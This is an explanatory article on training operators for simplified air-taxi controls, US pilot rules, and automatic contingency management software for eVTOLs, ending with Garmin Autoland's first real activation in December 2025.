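In both Auburn layouts, the operator moved the aircraft sideways by pushing the right stick left or right. In hover, the stick commanded a sideways speed in the airplane-style layout and a bank angle in the helicopter-style one. After each task, participants answered questions about control and workload that were adapted from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The table shows how many participants found the aircraft satisfactory without improvement.

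| Hovering task | Airplane style, of 21 | Helicopter style, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb 25 feet, hold, descend | 12 | 17 |
| Turn on the spot and hold | 20 | 16 |
| Move 400 feet sideways and stop | 7 | 6 |
| Circle a pole while facing it | 14 | 11 |
| Move diagonally to a target and hover | 13 | 9 |

Chakraborty's percentages for the sideways move in the helicopter-style layout add up to about 105, so the 6 in that row may be slightly wrong.

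Neither layout was better at everything. Participants often moved one control by accident while using another, and the tasks in which this happened differed between the layouts. In the helicopter-style layout, for example, some climbed or descended when they meant only to turn, because the left stick controlled both. Participants also had more trouble stopping sideways movement in that layout, because centring the stick levelled the aircraft but did not cancel its speed.

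When circling a pole, about four of the 21 participants still gave each layout a rating in the worst band, which generally means the workload was too high to do the task adequately. That is a high share for an aircraft with a stabilizing computer, although few air taxi trips would require this maneuver.

The participants also flew a complete trip by hand, following guidance on the display. They took off, cleared an obstacle, followed a route and landed on a pad. Several found it difficult to slow down and descend at the same time, as a landing approach requires. Several also said the guidance was too imprecise to lead them to a landing. Chakraborty attributed this to settings that still needed tuning.

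He concluded that all three groups, including the non-pilots, could perform the tasks with relatively little instruction or practice. This is good evidence that people can learn simplified controls quickly. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the simulated air was calm, the visibility was good and nothing failed. With only seven non-pilots, even perfect performance on every task would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35% among similar people.

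Milz and colleagues used a cockpit on a robotic arm that moved with the simulated aircraft, a tilt-wing with eight propellers. The stick pushes back against the operator's hand to guide it through the transition, and the operator can release it at any time without upsetting the aircraft. People without flying expertise adapted to the controls quickly, while conventionally trained pilots needed more time. Some of the Auburn airplane pilots were similarly confused when moving the right stick forward and back changed their speed. Old habits may therefore slow experienced pilots down at first, but that does not mean novices end up flying better. Milz and colleagues, who also left out wind and failures, call their results with human operators preliminary and say that firmer conclusions need a larger study.

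They also calculated that the fastest possible flight through a set course takes 127 seconds with the simplified controls and 113 seconds when commands go directly to the flight controller. The 12% difference comes mainly from keeping the different movements separate. It has little effect on an ordinary trip, but a slower transition uses more energy, which matters when the battery is nearly empty.

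Battiste and Strybel's scheme has been tested even less. They modelled the aircraft in virtual reality as a simple enlarged quadcopter, and when they described the scheme, only its developers had tried it. Below 5 knots the operator uses a hover mode, and above that a flight mode in which pushing the stick forward increases speed. Pulling a trigger then holds the speed and direction, so the operator can let go.

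### Ultralights and a test crash

People without a pilot licence already fly small eVTOLs outside the simulator. US ultralight rules permit this for recreation in single-seat aircraft that weigh less than 254 pounds empty, before allowances for safety equipment. The aircraft's design does not need to be certified. Pivotal, a Californian manufacturer, trains buyers of its single-seat Helix in about two weeks.

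These flights support the simulator findings on how fast people can learn the controls, but they are less useful as evidence for air taxis. The rules keep ultralights away from congested areas and limit them largely to daylight, and the pilot carries no passengers. Owners can also wait for a calm day, while air taxis fly on a schedule. The FAA cannot calculate a reliable accident rate for ultralights because their pilots do not have to report flying hours.

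No stick layout would remove the danger that caused a larger eVTOL to crash in 2022. The aircraft, a remotely piloted prototype of Joby's air taxi, crashed during a test of its speed limits. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that it had dived at 181 knots while the mechanism that tilts one of its propellers was behaving abnormally. This combination probably caused unanticipated aerodynamic effects. A propeller blade failed, and the damage that followed made the aircraft uncontrollable.

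Joby was deliberately flying faster than the aircraft would in service, so the crash is a poor guide to how often such failures would occur on passenger flights. But it illustrates a weakness of envelope protection, which can only enforce limits the designers know about. Once the damage had spread, more training in handling the controls would probably not have helped.

### What US rules allow

The FAA has changed its rules twice in ways that affect training for these aircraft. The first change, made in 2024 and effective from January 2025, covers powered lift, the category that includes most winged air taxis. It combines permanent amendments with special rules that last ten years.

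According to the FAA, the new rule lets pilots train in a powered-lift aircraft with a single set of controls. Older rules required a second set for the instructor. The Air Current notes that the change helps Joby and Archer, whose aircraft have only one pilot station. But an instructor may have no controls of their own to correct a student's mistake, which makes simulator training and software that prevents loss of control more important.

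The rule still requires air taxi pilots to have a type rating, a qualification for one particular model. AVweb's *New Powered Lift Final Rule Announced* expected the first pilots and instructors to be airline pilots with many hours and commercial pilots qualified to fly on instruments, not novices. The industry had wanted lighter requirements. In its comments on the draft rule, GAMA (2023) asked the FAA to reconsider the cost of an additional category rating and 50 hours of powered-lift flying for each pilot.

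The second change, in 2025, goes further in linking training to simplified controls, but it applies to light-sport aircraft and recreational pilots. According to the FAA's pilot briefing, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, the agency can designate an aircraft as having simplified flight controls when it certifies the design. Holders of a sport pilot licence, which requires less training than a private licence, may now fly helicopters, but only those with this designation. Simplified controls could include unconventional fly-by-wire systems, according to AIN (2025).

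The FAA also limits what such training counts for. Pilots of a designated aircraft need training and an instructor's approval for that specific make and model. Those who take the licence test in one get a licence restricted to that model, and must pass another test in an aircraft with conventional controls to remove the restriction. Except for some private pilot applicants, hours in these aircraft do not count towards the experience required for a higher licence. These limits make sense because a pilot may need a skill in the next model that software replaced in the first.

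MOSAIC does not allow sport pilots to fly powered lift. They may carry only one passenger, even in a four-seat aircraft, and cannot carry passengers for pay. When the FAA prepared the briefing, it had not designated any aircraft or determined what simplified flight controls would look like. Under US rules, therefore, simpler controls can in principle justify different training, but a company cannot yet put a lightly trained operator in charge of paying passengers.

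### What remains hard for the operator

To hold a sideways speed of zero, a simplified control system needs good data on how the aircraft is moving over the ground, and satellite signals are one source. Battiste and Strybel warn that tall buildings can interfere with those signals, and that the wind between them can change suddenly at a street corner. If the system loses its speed data but can still measure tilt, the stick would probably command a bank angle instead, and centring it would no longer stop the aircraft. The Auburn participants found this control mode harder even in calm air, and an operator might meet it for the first time in gusts beside a rooftop. A company could train operators in every control mode that a failure might leave them with, which lengthens the course, or fit enough independent sensors to make the fallback extremely unlikely, which adds cost and weight.

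Weather also calls for judgement that a control system does not supply. The NTSB investigated the crash of a conventional airplane whose pilot was not qualified to fly on instruments but kept going when he knew the weather ahead was getting worse. He probably became disoriented in cloud and lost control, and the airplane broke up after exceeding its speed limits. Stabilization and envelope protection might have prevented the loss of control, but he could still have flown into the cloud and would then have had to find a way out. An operating company can set strict weather limits before takeoff, but a person or an automated system still has to respond when the forecast is wrong.

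Deciding to divert is part of that response, and the operator may have only seconds to decide, as with the failed rotor above the closed pad. GAMA's review divides pilot tasks into 13 skill categories, and Head reports that automation is clearly better at handling and navigation, while humans still have an advantage in decision making. Diverting may also return some manual work to the operator. Software can manage the approach on a planned route, but an operator who has to guide the aircraft by hand to an unfamiliar site would need to slow down and descend at the same time, which several Auburn participants found difficult.

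A passenger may become ill, panic or unfasten a seat belt during the approach, and the operator may be the only person available to deal with it. Simplified controls let the operator look away for a moment, but the operator still has to judge whether a sick passenger needs the nearest landing site or the one closest to a hospital.

Operators also need training to communicate with air traffic control. Battiste and Strybel expect air taxis that serve major airports to cross between their own traffic system and the conventional one, which will require new procedures for voice or digital messages. They hope that simpler flying will free the operator's attention for this work, but the operator also needs to know how to respond to a controller. For example, a controller might tell an air taxi to wait ten minutes for other traffic when it has only enough energy for five. The operator has to recognize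 the problem, refuse the instruction and declare an emergency in words that the controller will understand at once.

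## How an automatic contingency manager works

With simplified controls, the operator must still decide where to land after a failure, perhaps within seconds. An automatic contingency manager is software that makes this decision instead. It detects the contingency, works out what the aircraft can still do, chooses a response and carries it out.

The *voloCHRIS Final Project Report* (2020), by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the air taxi maker Volocopter, describes their early attempt to build an automatic contingency manager for a passenger eVTOL. Engineers tested a prototype on a scaled-down aircraft. They wanted its decisions to be correct, quick, deterministic and transparent. Deterministic software always gives the same response to the same inputs, which makes it easier to test. These aims can conflict. A fixed list of responses is quick and easy to inspect, but it doesn't cover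 events that nobody foresaw. Software that can cope with more events is usually harder to check.

### Types of contingency

*Contingency Management Concept Generation for U-space System* (Altun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts contingencies into five classes by cause. U-space is Europe's planned system of digital traffic services for drones and air taxis. The last column of the table adds what the software would need to detect each class.

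| Class | Examples | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Motor or power failure, loss of satellite navigation, lost link (no data connection to the ground) | Sensors on the aircraft |
| Human | Sick or distracted pilot, wrong decision | A check on the operator's responses, or a call from a passenger |
| Data | Cyberattack, outdated map of closed airspace, wrong weather data | A second source for comparison |
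| Infrastructure | Closed landing site, debris on the pad, failed navigation equipment on the ground | Messages from ground staff, cameras |
| Environment | Storm, bird strike, volcanic ash | Forecasts and onboard sensors |

DLR and Volocopter started from a typical flight instead and listed seven cases to handle first. These are a change of landing site, priority traffic on the route, too little distance from another aircraft, lost link, failure of the equipment aircraft use to detect each other, an overheated motor, and a battery at its charge limit. They specify how to detect and respond to each case, so their list is closer to what a programmer needs. Two of the cases are conflicts with other traffic, which don't clearly fit any of the five causes.

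In *Automated Contingency Management for Passenger-Carrying Urban Air Mobility Operations*, Mudumba classifies risks by how much people know about them. Engineers know, for example, that a battery can go into thermal runaway, in which one overheating cell heats the next. They also know that their estimates of a battery's remaining energy are uncertain. Mudumba is more concerned about contingencies that nobody has discovered and those that somebody knew of but nobody prepared for.

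### One failure, step by step

Suppose an air taxi with five people aboard is cruising 300 metres above a city, with its wing providing the lift. It has three battery packs with 11 kWh left in each when one of them starts to overheat. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The software repeats nine steps until the aircraft has landed.

| Step | Input | Output in this case | Typical error |
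|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Temperatures, voltages, motor speeds, position | An alert that one pack is much hotter than the others | Too many false alarms, or an alert that comes too late |
| Diagnose | The alert and related readings | The pack is overheating and the sensor is sound | Blaming the wrong component |
| Estimate remaining capability | The diagnosis and a model of the aircraft | 22 kWh left without the hot pack; enough power for one vertical landing | Treating worn packs as if they were new |
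| Predict | Capability, wind, possible routes | Energy and temperature over the next few minutes | Wind that differs from the forecast |
| List landing options | Map, status of sites, predicted energy | Three sites within reach | Outdated information about a site |
| Choose | Probability and harm of each outcome | One site and a route to it | Badly chosen weights |
| Fly | The route and the aircraft's new limits | Commands to motors and control surfaces | A route that the damaged aircraft cannot follow |
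| Inform others | The decision and the reason for it | Messages to the operator, controllers, nearby aircraft and the site | A message that arrives late or not at all |
| Reassess | New measurements | The same plan or a better one | Switching back and forth, or keeping a bad plan |

The capability estimate has to cover power as well as energy. The two healthy packs hold enough energy for about seven minutes of cruise at 180 kilowatts. A vertical landing may take four times as much power, which the packs might not be able to supply even if they can sustain cruise. A display that shows only the remaining charge would not reveal this problem.

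NASA has tried several of these steps on small drones. In the system that Ancel and colleagues (2022) describe, onboard automation selects a response and changes the autopilot's mode if necessary. It also sends the remote operator a message about what the monitor has detected and what the aircraft will do. Ancel and colleagues (2024) report flights with successive or simultaneous hazards, in which a separate function ranked the available responses and triggered one, either automatically or through the pilot. Radio calls to controllers can also be automatic, as in Garmin Autoland, an emergency landing system for small airplanes.

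If two sites score almost the same when the software reassesses its plan, small changes in the energy estimate can make the aircraft turn towards one and then the other, wasting energy each time. The software needs a rule to prevent this, such as keeping its current plan unless another is better by a clear margin.

### Which sites are within reach

A landing site counts as reachable if it meets this condition:

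cautious estimate of energy left > energy needed to fly there and land + reserve

Subtracting two standard deviations from the best estimate of the battery's energy gives a cautious estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the battery will hold at least that much energy in about 98% of cases.

The energy needed depends heavily on how the aircraft lands. In a worked example from Leeham News, an aviation trade publication, an eVTOL with 114 kWh of usable energy uses 20.8 kWh, or nearly a fifth, for descent, approach and vertical landing. Tekaslan and Atkins (2025), in *Gradient Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning*, point out that a winged eVTOL with a low battery can stay up longer if it does not convert to vertical flight. A runway several kilometres away may therefore be easier to reach than a nearer pad.

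If all power fails, a winged aircraft can reach only what lies within gliding range. From 300 metres, an aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends would travel about 3 kilometres. Mudumba used this kind of calculation to find a minimum cruising height for each of 434 possible trips in the Chicago area, treating every public airport and heliport as an emergency landing site. Flying higher brings more sites within range, but the climb uses more energy.

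### Why the nearest site may not be the best

Among the reachable sites, the manager should choose the one with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × harm if it happens)

Harm includes injuries to people below, which the software has to estimate from population data and a model of the crash. *Comprehensive risk assessment and utilization for contingency management of future AAM system* proposes preparing two maps in advance, one for the probability of a contingency and another for its severity, based on population, traffic and obstacles. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the severity map helps to choose an emergency landing zone.

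In the example, the software disconnects the hot pack. Its best estimate of the remaining energy is 22 kWh with a standard deviation of 1 kWh, so the cautious estimate is 20 kWh. Cruising takes 1 kWh per kilometre, a vertical landing 9 kWh and a runway landing 2 kWh. The reserve is 3 kWh. One of the sites is a vertiport, a landing site built for eVTOLs.

| Site | Distance | Energy needed plus reserve | Chance of a crash | Deaths in a crash | Expected deaths |
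|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop pad among towers | 2 km | 14 kWh | 1 in 500 | 8 | 0.016 |
| Vertiport by a river | 6 km | 18 kWh | 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Airport runway | 10 km | 15 kWh | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.0025 |

The aircraft can reach all three sites, and the vertiport is the best choice. The rooftop is nearest, but gusts between the towers and a busy street below make it 16 times as dangerous. The runway takes less energy than the vertiport because the aircraft does not have to hover, but the longer flight gives the damaged battery more time to fail.

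The choice changes if the software is less certain about the battery, even though its best estimate stays at 22 kWh.

| Standard deviation | Cautious estimate | Sites within reach | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 20 kWh | All three | Vertiport |
| 2.5 kWh | 17 kWh | Rooftop and runway | Runway |
| 3.75 kWh | 14.5 kWh | Rooftop | Rooftop |

When the battery's state is most uncertain, the aircraft has to land at the most dangerous site. Better battery measurements would make this flight safer without adding energy.

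A strict cut-off rules out the vertiport even though the cautious estimate is only 1 kWh short. The software would make the same choice if it instead treated running out of energy as one more possible outcome. If running out over the city would kill 10 people, and the standard deviation is 2.5 kWh, the expected deaths are about 0.027 for the vertiport, 0.016 for the rooftop and 0.003 for the runway. The choices in the other two rows of the table also stay the same.

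*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) contains a similar calculation for a small quadcopter that must stay near the ground when its battery is low. The planned path became more cautious when the battery level was uncertain.

### NASA's three-part architecture

Gregory and colleagues call existing contingency management highly prescribed and rule-based. Their design, Intelligent Contingency Management, is meant to handle unanticipated events as well. It has three main components, each with its own models, and it updates these models with data during the flight.

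The vehicle capability component estimates what the aircraft can do now. Engineers first build a model of the aircraft from wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations. In flight, the software uses sensor data to correct the model, then works out the limits within which the aircraft can fly safely.

The future state component predicts what the aircraft will still be able to reach, given its present capability. Each prediction must include its uncertainty, as the battery estimate above did. The mission execution component then decides whether to continue, plans a route and controls the aircraft, accounting for weather, traffic rules and noise.

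The components exchange data throughout the flight. If the air taxi uses more energy than expected on its way to the vertiport, the capability component lowers its estimate of the remaining energy. The future state component may then remove the vertiport from the reachable sites, in which case mission execution needs a new route.

The main advantage of this design is that the software can sometimes respond to a failure without identifying it first. If the aircraft turns more slowly than the model predicts, the software can tighten the limits without establishing whether the cause is ice, damage or a weak motor. Software that relies on a fixed list of failures cannot do this. However, the paper by Gregory and colleagues proposes the design and reports no test results. They say that collecting enough data, and reducing its uncertainty enough for safe decisions, is a serious difficulty. They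 recommend building the system in layers, so that companies can use the mature parts before the rest is ready.

### Response tables

The simplest contingency manager looks up the response to each event in a table. *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) describes a small drone that works this way. If the battery is low, the drone abandons its mission and returns to its charging pad. If the battery is critically low, it lands where it is. If it cannot see the markers on the pad, it flies a spiral until it finds them.

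An air taxi's response to a contingency has to depend on its position. Landing on the spot is a reasonable rule for a small drone, but an air taxi that did so above a busy street could kill people. Volocopter planned to fly only on defined routes between known sites and to carry weather, traffic and obstacle data on board, so that the software could work without a connection to the ground. Engineers can prepare a great deal when the routes and sites are known. Altun and colleagues cite work by Ortlieb and others, who compute many trajectories in advance and select one during the contingency.

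With 40 failures, 50 positions along a route, 10 energy levels and 8 wind directions, the table has 160,000 entries. Covering every pair of failures adds another 3.1 million. A computer can store that many, but engineers have to show that the entries are safe. The table also doesn't cover any failure missing from the list.

### Planners that search for a landing path

A search-based planner calculates a path after the failure. Starting from the aircraft's current position, it tries short maneuvers such as a turn or a straight descent, scores each result, and continues from the most promising ones until it reaches a landing site. The score can include almost anything engineers can map, such as population density, which changes abruptly from one block to the next and so causes trouble for methods that need smooth functions.

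Ella Atkins and her colleagues have developed such planners under the name assured contingency landing management. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) extended their earlier planner to account for air traffic. The planner first ranks landing sites by a weighted score. Reachability, measured by the aircraft's height relative to its distance from the site, has a weight of 0.5. Avoiding commercial airports and avoiding military fields each have a weight of 0.15, headwind has 0.1 and runway size has 0.05.

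This score does not measure expected harm. A military base loses three times as many points for being military as it can gain for the size of its runway. That weighting may suit the air force and other traffic better than it does the people on board.

Tekaslan and Atkins tested the planner on 1,000 simulated engine failures around Washington, D.C., with six airfields to choose from. They compared its search with Dubins paths, which consist only of tight turns and straight lines and are very quick to calculate. The planner's search failed in 18 cases and the Dubins method in seven, but at least one of them always found a path. In the 975 cases where both succeeded, the search path had less exposure to other traffic in 621, more in 95 and about the same in 259. Average exposure was equivalent to 3.9 seconds in the busiest airspace for the search paths, compared with 8.1 seconds for the Dubins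 paths.

The search for a path to the best site did not always finish in time. Tekaslan and Atkins set a limit of 3 seconds, about the time it takes to steady the airplane after an engine failure. On a laptop, the search took 2.9 seconds on average and 28 at most. When the planner also had to consider people on the ground, the average rose to 9 seconds and the maximum to 55. In cases where the search and the Dubins path gave noticeably different results, the search produced a better path within 3 seconds 62% of the time, but only 36% of the time with ground risk included. The Dubins path takes well under a second to compute, so it can serve as a fallback.

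In one version, the software automatically flies the lower-risk path. In another, it shows both paths to a pilot or ground operator, who picks one. This keeps a person in the decision, but a startled person may take longer to choose than the software took to calculate both paths.

Every planner has to trade off risks to different groups of people. In one simulated failure, the search path cut exposure to air traffic from 5.6 seconds to 0.3 but increased the exposure of people on the ground from 28 seconds to 148, because it crossed more densely populated areas. Different weights on the two risks could have led the planner to choose the other path.

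These tests used a model of a gliding Cessna 182, a small conventional airplane. Tekaslan and Atkins (2025) treat it as a stand-in for a four-passenger air taxi flying on its wing, which is reasonable for the cruise. But the model leaves out the battery and the vertical landing. The planner also assumes that at least one site is reachable and that the wind is steady and known. An air taxi would need other software to confirm both assumptions first.

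### Software that learns from simulated flights

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. Most of the calculation happens before the flight, so the agent can respond quickly when something fails.

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden (2023) did this for air taxi contingencies in *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management*. They simulated 50 to 500 aircraft flying between 29 vertiports around New York, with demand based on taxi and ride-hailing trips. An agent could turn the aircraft by 5 degrees, leave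 it alone, return it to its route, or land it immediately.

They had not yet reported results for a trained agent. Without one, the share of aircraft that reached their destination depended mainly on the battery. It was about 46% when the maximum starting energy was 50 kWh, 87% at 150 kWh and 94% at 250 kWh.

In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) trained two agents on increasingly difficult tasks. The agents first learned to reach the destination, then to divert when energy was low, and later to avoid dangerous areas and cope with wind. To test the agents, the researchers simulated 100 days with up to 100 aircraft in the air at once. Each aircraft started with 20 to 250 kWh of energy. Most planned routes crossed an area where aircraft could lose the ability to navigate safely.

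| Who chose the response | Aircraft that reached a vertiport |
|---|---|
| Learned agent SACD-A | 95.2% |
| Learned agent D2MAV-A | 91.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 76.1% |
| Nobody | 46.2% |

With the hand-written rules, 21.8% of aircraft lost the ability to navigate in the dangerous area. With SACD-A, 0.07% did, because the agent had learned to fly around that area.

The improvement is large, but these figures are not accident rates. Some simulated aircraft set out with energy for only two minutes of flight, which no sensible company would allow, and perhaps no policy could have saved all of them. The hand-written rules were also a fairly weak baseline, because they had little information about hazards farther along the route and allowed some risk of entering the dangerous area. Alvarez and colleagues did not compare the agents with a search-based planner like the one tested around Washington.

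An agent's behaviour also depends on its rewards. In this study, reaching the destination earned 1 point and reaching an alternative vertiport 0.5, while running out of energy cost 2. Suppose an agent can either divert safely or continue with some risk of running out. Leaving aside the smaller penalties and the one for people below, it scores more by continuing as long as that risk is below one in six:

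5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0.5

Nobody would accept that risk with passengers on board. Alvarez and colleagues adjusted the rewards by hand so that the agents would learn well, and an operating company would need to set them very differently.

Training took 798 million simulated flights, or 266 million flight hours. At one stage an agent got worse at avoiding dangerous areas as it learned to save more aircraft from running out of energy, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers responded by storing more of its past experience and reusing it in training. The trained agents still sometimes flew odd routes that might be unsuitable in real traffic.

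*Prescribing Optimal Health-Aware Operation for Urban Air Mobility with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that takes the battery's condition into account when choosing destinations, their order and the altitude. The agent can also respond to unexpected weather. The tests used a simulated NASA multirotor design.

| | Response table | Search-based planner | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
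| Main calculation | Before the flight | After the failure | During training |
| Response time | Almost immediate | Seconds, sometimes close to a minute | Very short |
| New combination of events | No entry | Can work if the aircraft model is still right | May work if it resembles the training |
| How engineers can check it | Inspect and test the entries | Check each path against the aircraft's limits | Mostly by testing many cases |

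Companies can combine these methods. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest running the slower searches before takeoff and storing the paths, in effect using search to fill a response table. This seems a better starting point than a learned agent for early air taxis on a few fixed routes, because engineers can examine the stored paths and a quick search can handle some of the cases the table does not cover.

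### Where the method breaks

An alert from a sensor is weak evidence if real faults are rarer than sensor faults. Suppose a battery pack overheats once in 100,000 flight hours, while its sensor wrongly reports overheating once in 10,000. Ten of every eleven alerts are then false. If the software diverts after every alert, passengers will face many unnecessary emergency landings, but waiting for more evidence gives a real fire time to spread.

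Acting on the wrong diagnosis can be worse than either. If the software disconnects a healthy pack by mistake and then has to disconnect the hot one too, the air taxi is left with 11 kWh, just enough for the rooftop with no reserve. A single pack also may not deliver enough power for a vertical landing. A more careful manager would keep both diagnoses open for a few seconds and start with an action that suits either, such as turning towards a site within reach in both cases.

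If a failure is not in the model, the planner may produce a path that looks safe but that the aircraft cannot fly. Software can detect this when the aircraft stops responding as predicted, and the continuous corrections in NASA's design might restore a usable model if the damage is stable. Those corrections would not have helped once Joby's prototype became uncontrollable in 2022. DLR and Volocopter give a parachute as an example of an emergency response for situations no longer under control. However, a parachute needs some height to open, and the aircraft comes down wherever the wind takes it.

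A landing site can also become occupied while the aircraft is on its way. In the battery example, suppose the runway is 5 kilometres beyond the vertiport. When the air taxi arrives over the vertiport, a cautious estimate of its remaining energy is 14 kWh. Continuing to the runway takes 10 kWh including the reserve, so it can still go there if the pad is blocked. If the software detects the obstacle only after the aircraft has used 6 kWh to slow down and hover, 8 kWh remains. Accelerating again takes about 4 kWh, which raises the energy needed to reach the runway to 11 kWh even without a reserve. The software therefore has to confirm that the pad is clear before the aircraft slows down.

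The aircraft may also fail to detect an obstacle. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex* (2023) addresses this problem for vertical landings by adapting a form of run-time assurance that can verifiably avoid collisions even when the main obstacle detection is faulty. The aircraft still needs enough energy to land elsewhere.

Several aircraft may choose the same site at once, since similar software with similar data tends to give the same answer. Suppose four air taxis divert to the vertiport together and each occupies the only pad for two minutes. The fourth has to circle for six minutes, which takes 18 kWh. If it started with 22 kWh and flew 6 kilometres to get there, it has only 16 kWh left and would crash before it could land, even though each aircraft chose the best site for itself.

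The reinforcement-learning experiments do not test this situation. The 2023 simulator had a pad for every aircraft plus a spare at each vertiport, and the 2024 tests gave vertiports unlimited capacity. Spare pads help with isolated failures, but a storm or a loss of satellite navigation can force many aircraft to divert at once. Altun and colleagues therefore require contingency procedures to stay within airspace capacity and take other users into account.

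One solution is a traffic service that reserves pads. *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (2026) suggests this with its focus on priority among arriving drones. Order of arrival would be a poor basis for priority, because an aircraft that can reach only the vertiport needs the pad even if it arrives after one that can also reach the runway. An aircraft with a lost link cannot reserve a pad, so the service has to predict where it will go and keep that pad free. This is much easier if the aircraft's response comes from a fixed table that the service also has.

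## The person on board when automation takes over

Once an automatic contingency manager has chosen a landing site, it can either show the site to the operator and wait for a response or immediately turn the aircraft towards it. The designer has to decide which it does and whether the operator can stop it.

### Advice, veto and no override

Some automation only advises, so nothing happens until a person agrees. Other automation acts by itself unless a person vetoes the action. A few functions act by themselves, and the person cannot override them.

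| | Advises | Acts unless vetoed | Acts without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that proposes a new landing site | Garmin Autoland, which lands an airplane whose pilot has collapsed | Stabilization of an eVTOL in hover |
| Who can start it | The software or the operator | The software, the pilot or, with Autoland, any passenger | Nobody needs to; it runs throughout the flight |
| Who can cancel it | The operator, by ignoring it | The pilot | Nobody, in normal flight |
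| How long a handover takes | As long as the operator takes to decide | Seconds or less for the software to take over; often longer for a person to take control back | There is no handover |
| Who answers for the result | The operator | The pilot in command, even if the software started by itself | Formally the pilot in command; in practice mostly the manufacturer |

These arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. Automation that only gives advice can't help an operator who has fainted. Automation that acts unless the operator vetoes its plan still works in that case, but it will also carry out a bad plan that a confused operator fails to reject.

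When software has to act within a second, the operator has no time to judge the action before it starts and can at best use a veto to cut short a mistake already under way.

When automation takes over, legal responsibility shifts less than control does. Under US rules, the pilot in command remains the final authority whatever the software is doing. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification, told The Air Current that only people, or organizations made up of people, can be accountable. A company could therefore hold a lightly trained operator responsible for decisions the operator lacked the knowledge and time to judge.

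### How Garmin Autoland works

A crash in 1999 inspired Autoland. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering controllers, and it flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, began flight tests of Autoland in 2014 and won its first certification in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

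FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) describe the sequence:

1. **Activation.** Anyone on board can press a guarded button. The system can also start by itself if the airplane flies erratically or has made an automatic emergency descent, but it first checks whether the pilot responds. A notice from the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, lists a long period of pilot inactivity as another trigger.
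2. **Stabilization.** The autopilot and automatic throttle hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if there is high ground nearby.
3. **Warning.** The airplane transmits an emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday message on the pilot's last frequency and on the emergency frequency. It then waits 25 seconds, so that controllers can move other traffic.
4. **Choice of airport.** The software weighs weather, wind, runway length and whether the airport has a control tower. It considers only runways with a published satellite-guided approach.
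5. **Approach.** The airplane flies to the runway, circling down first if it is too high. It tells the passengers what it is about to do and shows them the route.
6. **Landing.** The system brakes to a stop, shuts down the engines and keeps announcing that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

Autoland can't detect other aircraft, or people and vehicles on a runway. It doesn't follow controllers' instructions or check notices about closed runways. According to The Air Current, it also can't abandon a landing and try again. Controllers and other pilots have to keep everything out of its way. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns.

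An air taxi with a small battery could not do that for long. Even the 25-second pause might be too long, because in the earlier example of a rotor failing above a closed pad, the operator had 25 seconds in total to notice the failure, understand it and choose another site.

No company has yet certified a comparable system for vertical landings. Skyryse, a Californian company, announced in March 2026 that it would develop one for helicopters and airplanes, but it has not set a date for the system's entry into service. In 2025, the company demonstrated automatic touchdowns without engine power in a modified Robinson R66 helicopter.

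### A lower standard for a rare emergency

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades. Their landing systems are used on ordinary passenger flights and must fail extremely rarely, so they have two or three copies of the main equipment. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept less redundancy for Autoland, which lands an aircraft when the pilot no longer can. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that losing the pilot is "post-catastrophic", meaning that without Autoland the people on board would probably die anyway.

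Suppose, for illustration, that pilots of these airplanes become incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that Autoland fails once in 1,000 activations. Autoland would then fail when needed about once in a billion hours. Suppose also that an air taxi company uses the same system for every contingency its operators can't handle, and that these contingencies occur once in 10,000 hours. The system would then fail when needed once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often.

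The company might still be right to use the system. If a novice would crash in one of every 20 such contingencies, a system that fails once in 1,000 is 50 times safer than leaving the novice to cope. But the case for certifying the system to a lower standard would be much weaker, because it would no longer be a last resort for a rare event. The company would need reliability closer to that of an airliner's system.

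### The landing of 20 December 2025

Garmin's Autoland first took over in a real emergency on a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop that two pilots were flying out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. At about 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, a situation Garmin had not designed Autoland for. The emergency descent system and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the software chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

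AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes a recording of the airport's radio frequency, in which a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The King Air landed safely after the tower controller treated it as if it had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and made other aircraft wait.

Another pilot in the area heard one of the King Air's crew on the emergency frequency, reporting the loss of pressure through what sounded like an oxygen mask. The crew could not change to the tower's frequency without cancelling Autoland, so the false report of incapacitation went out repeatedly and the pilots had no good way to correct it. According to The Air Current, Garmin had spent less time thinking about what a conscious pilot would need than worrying about frantic passengers touching the controls.

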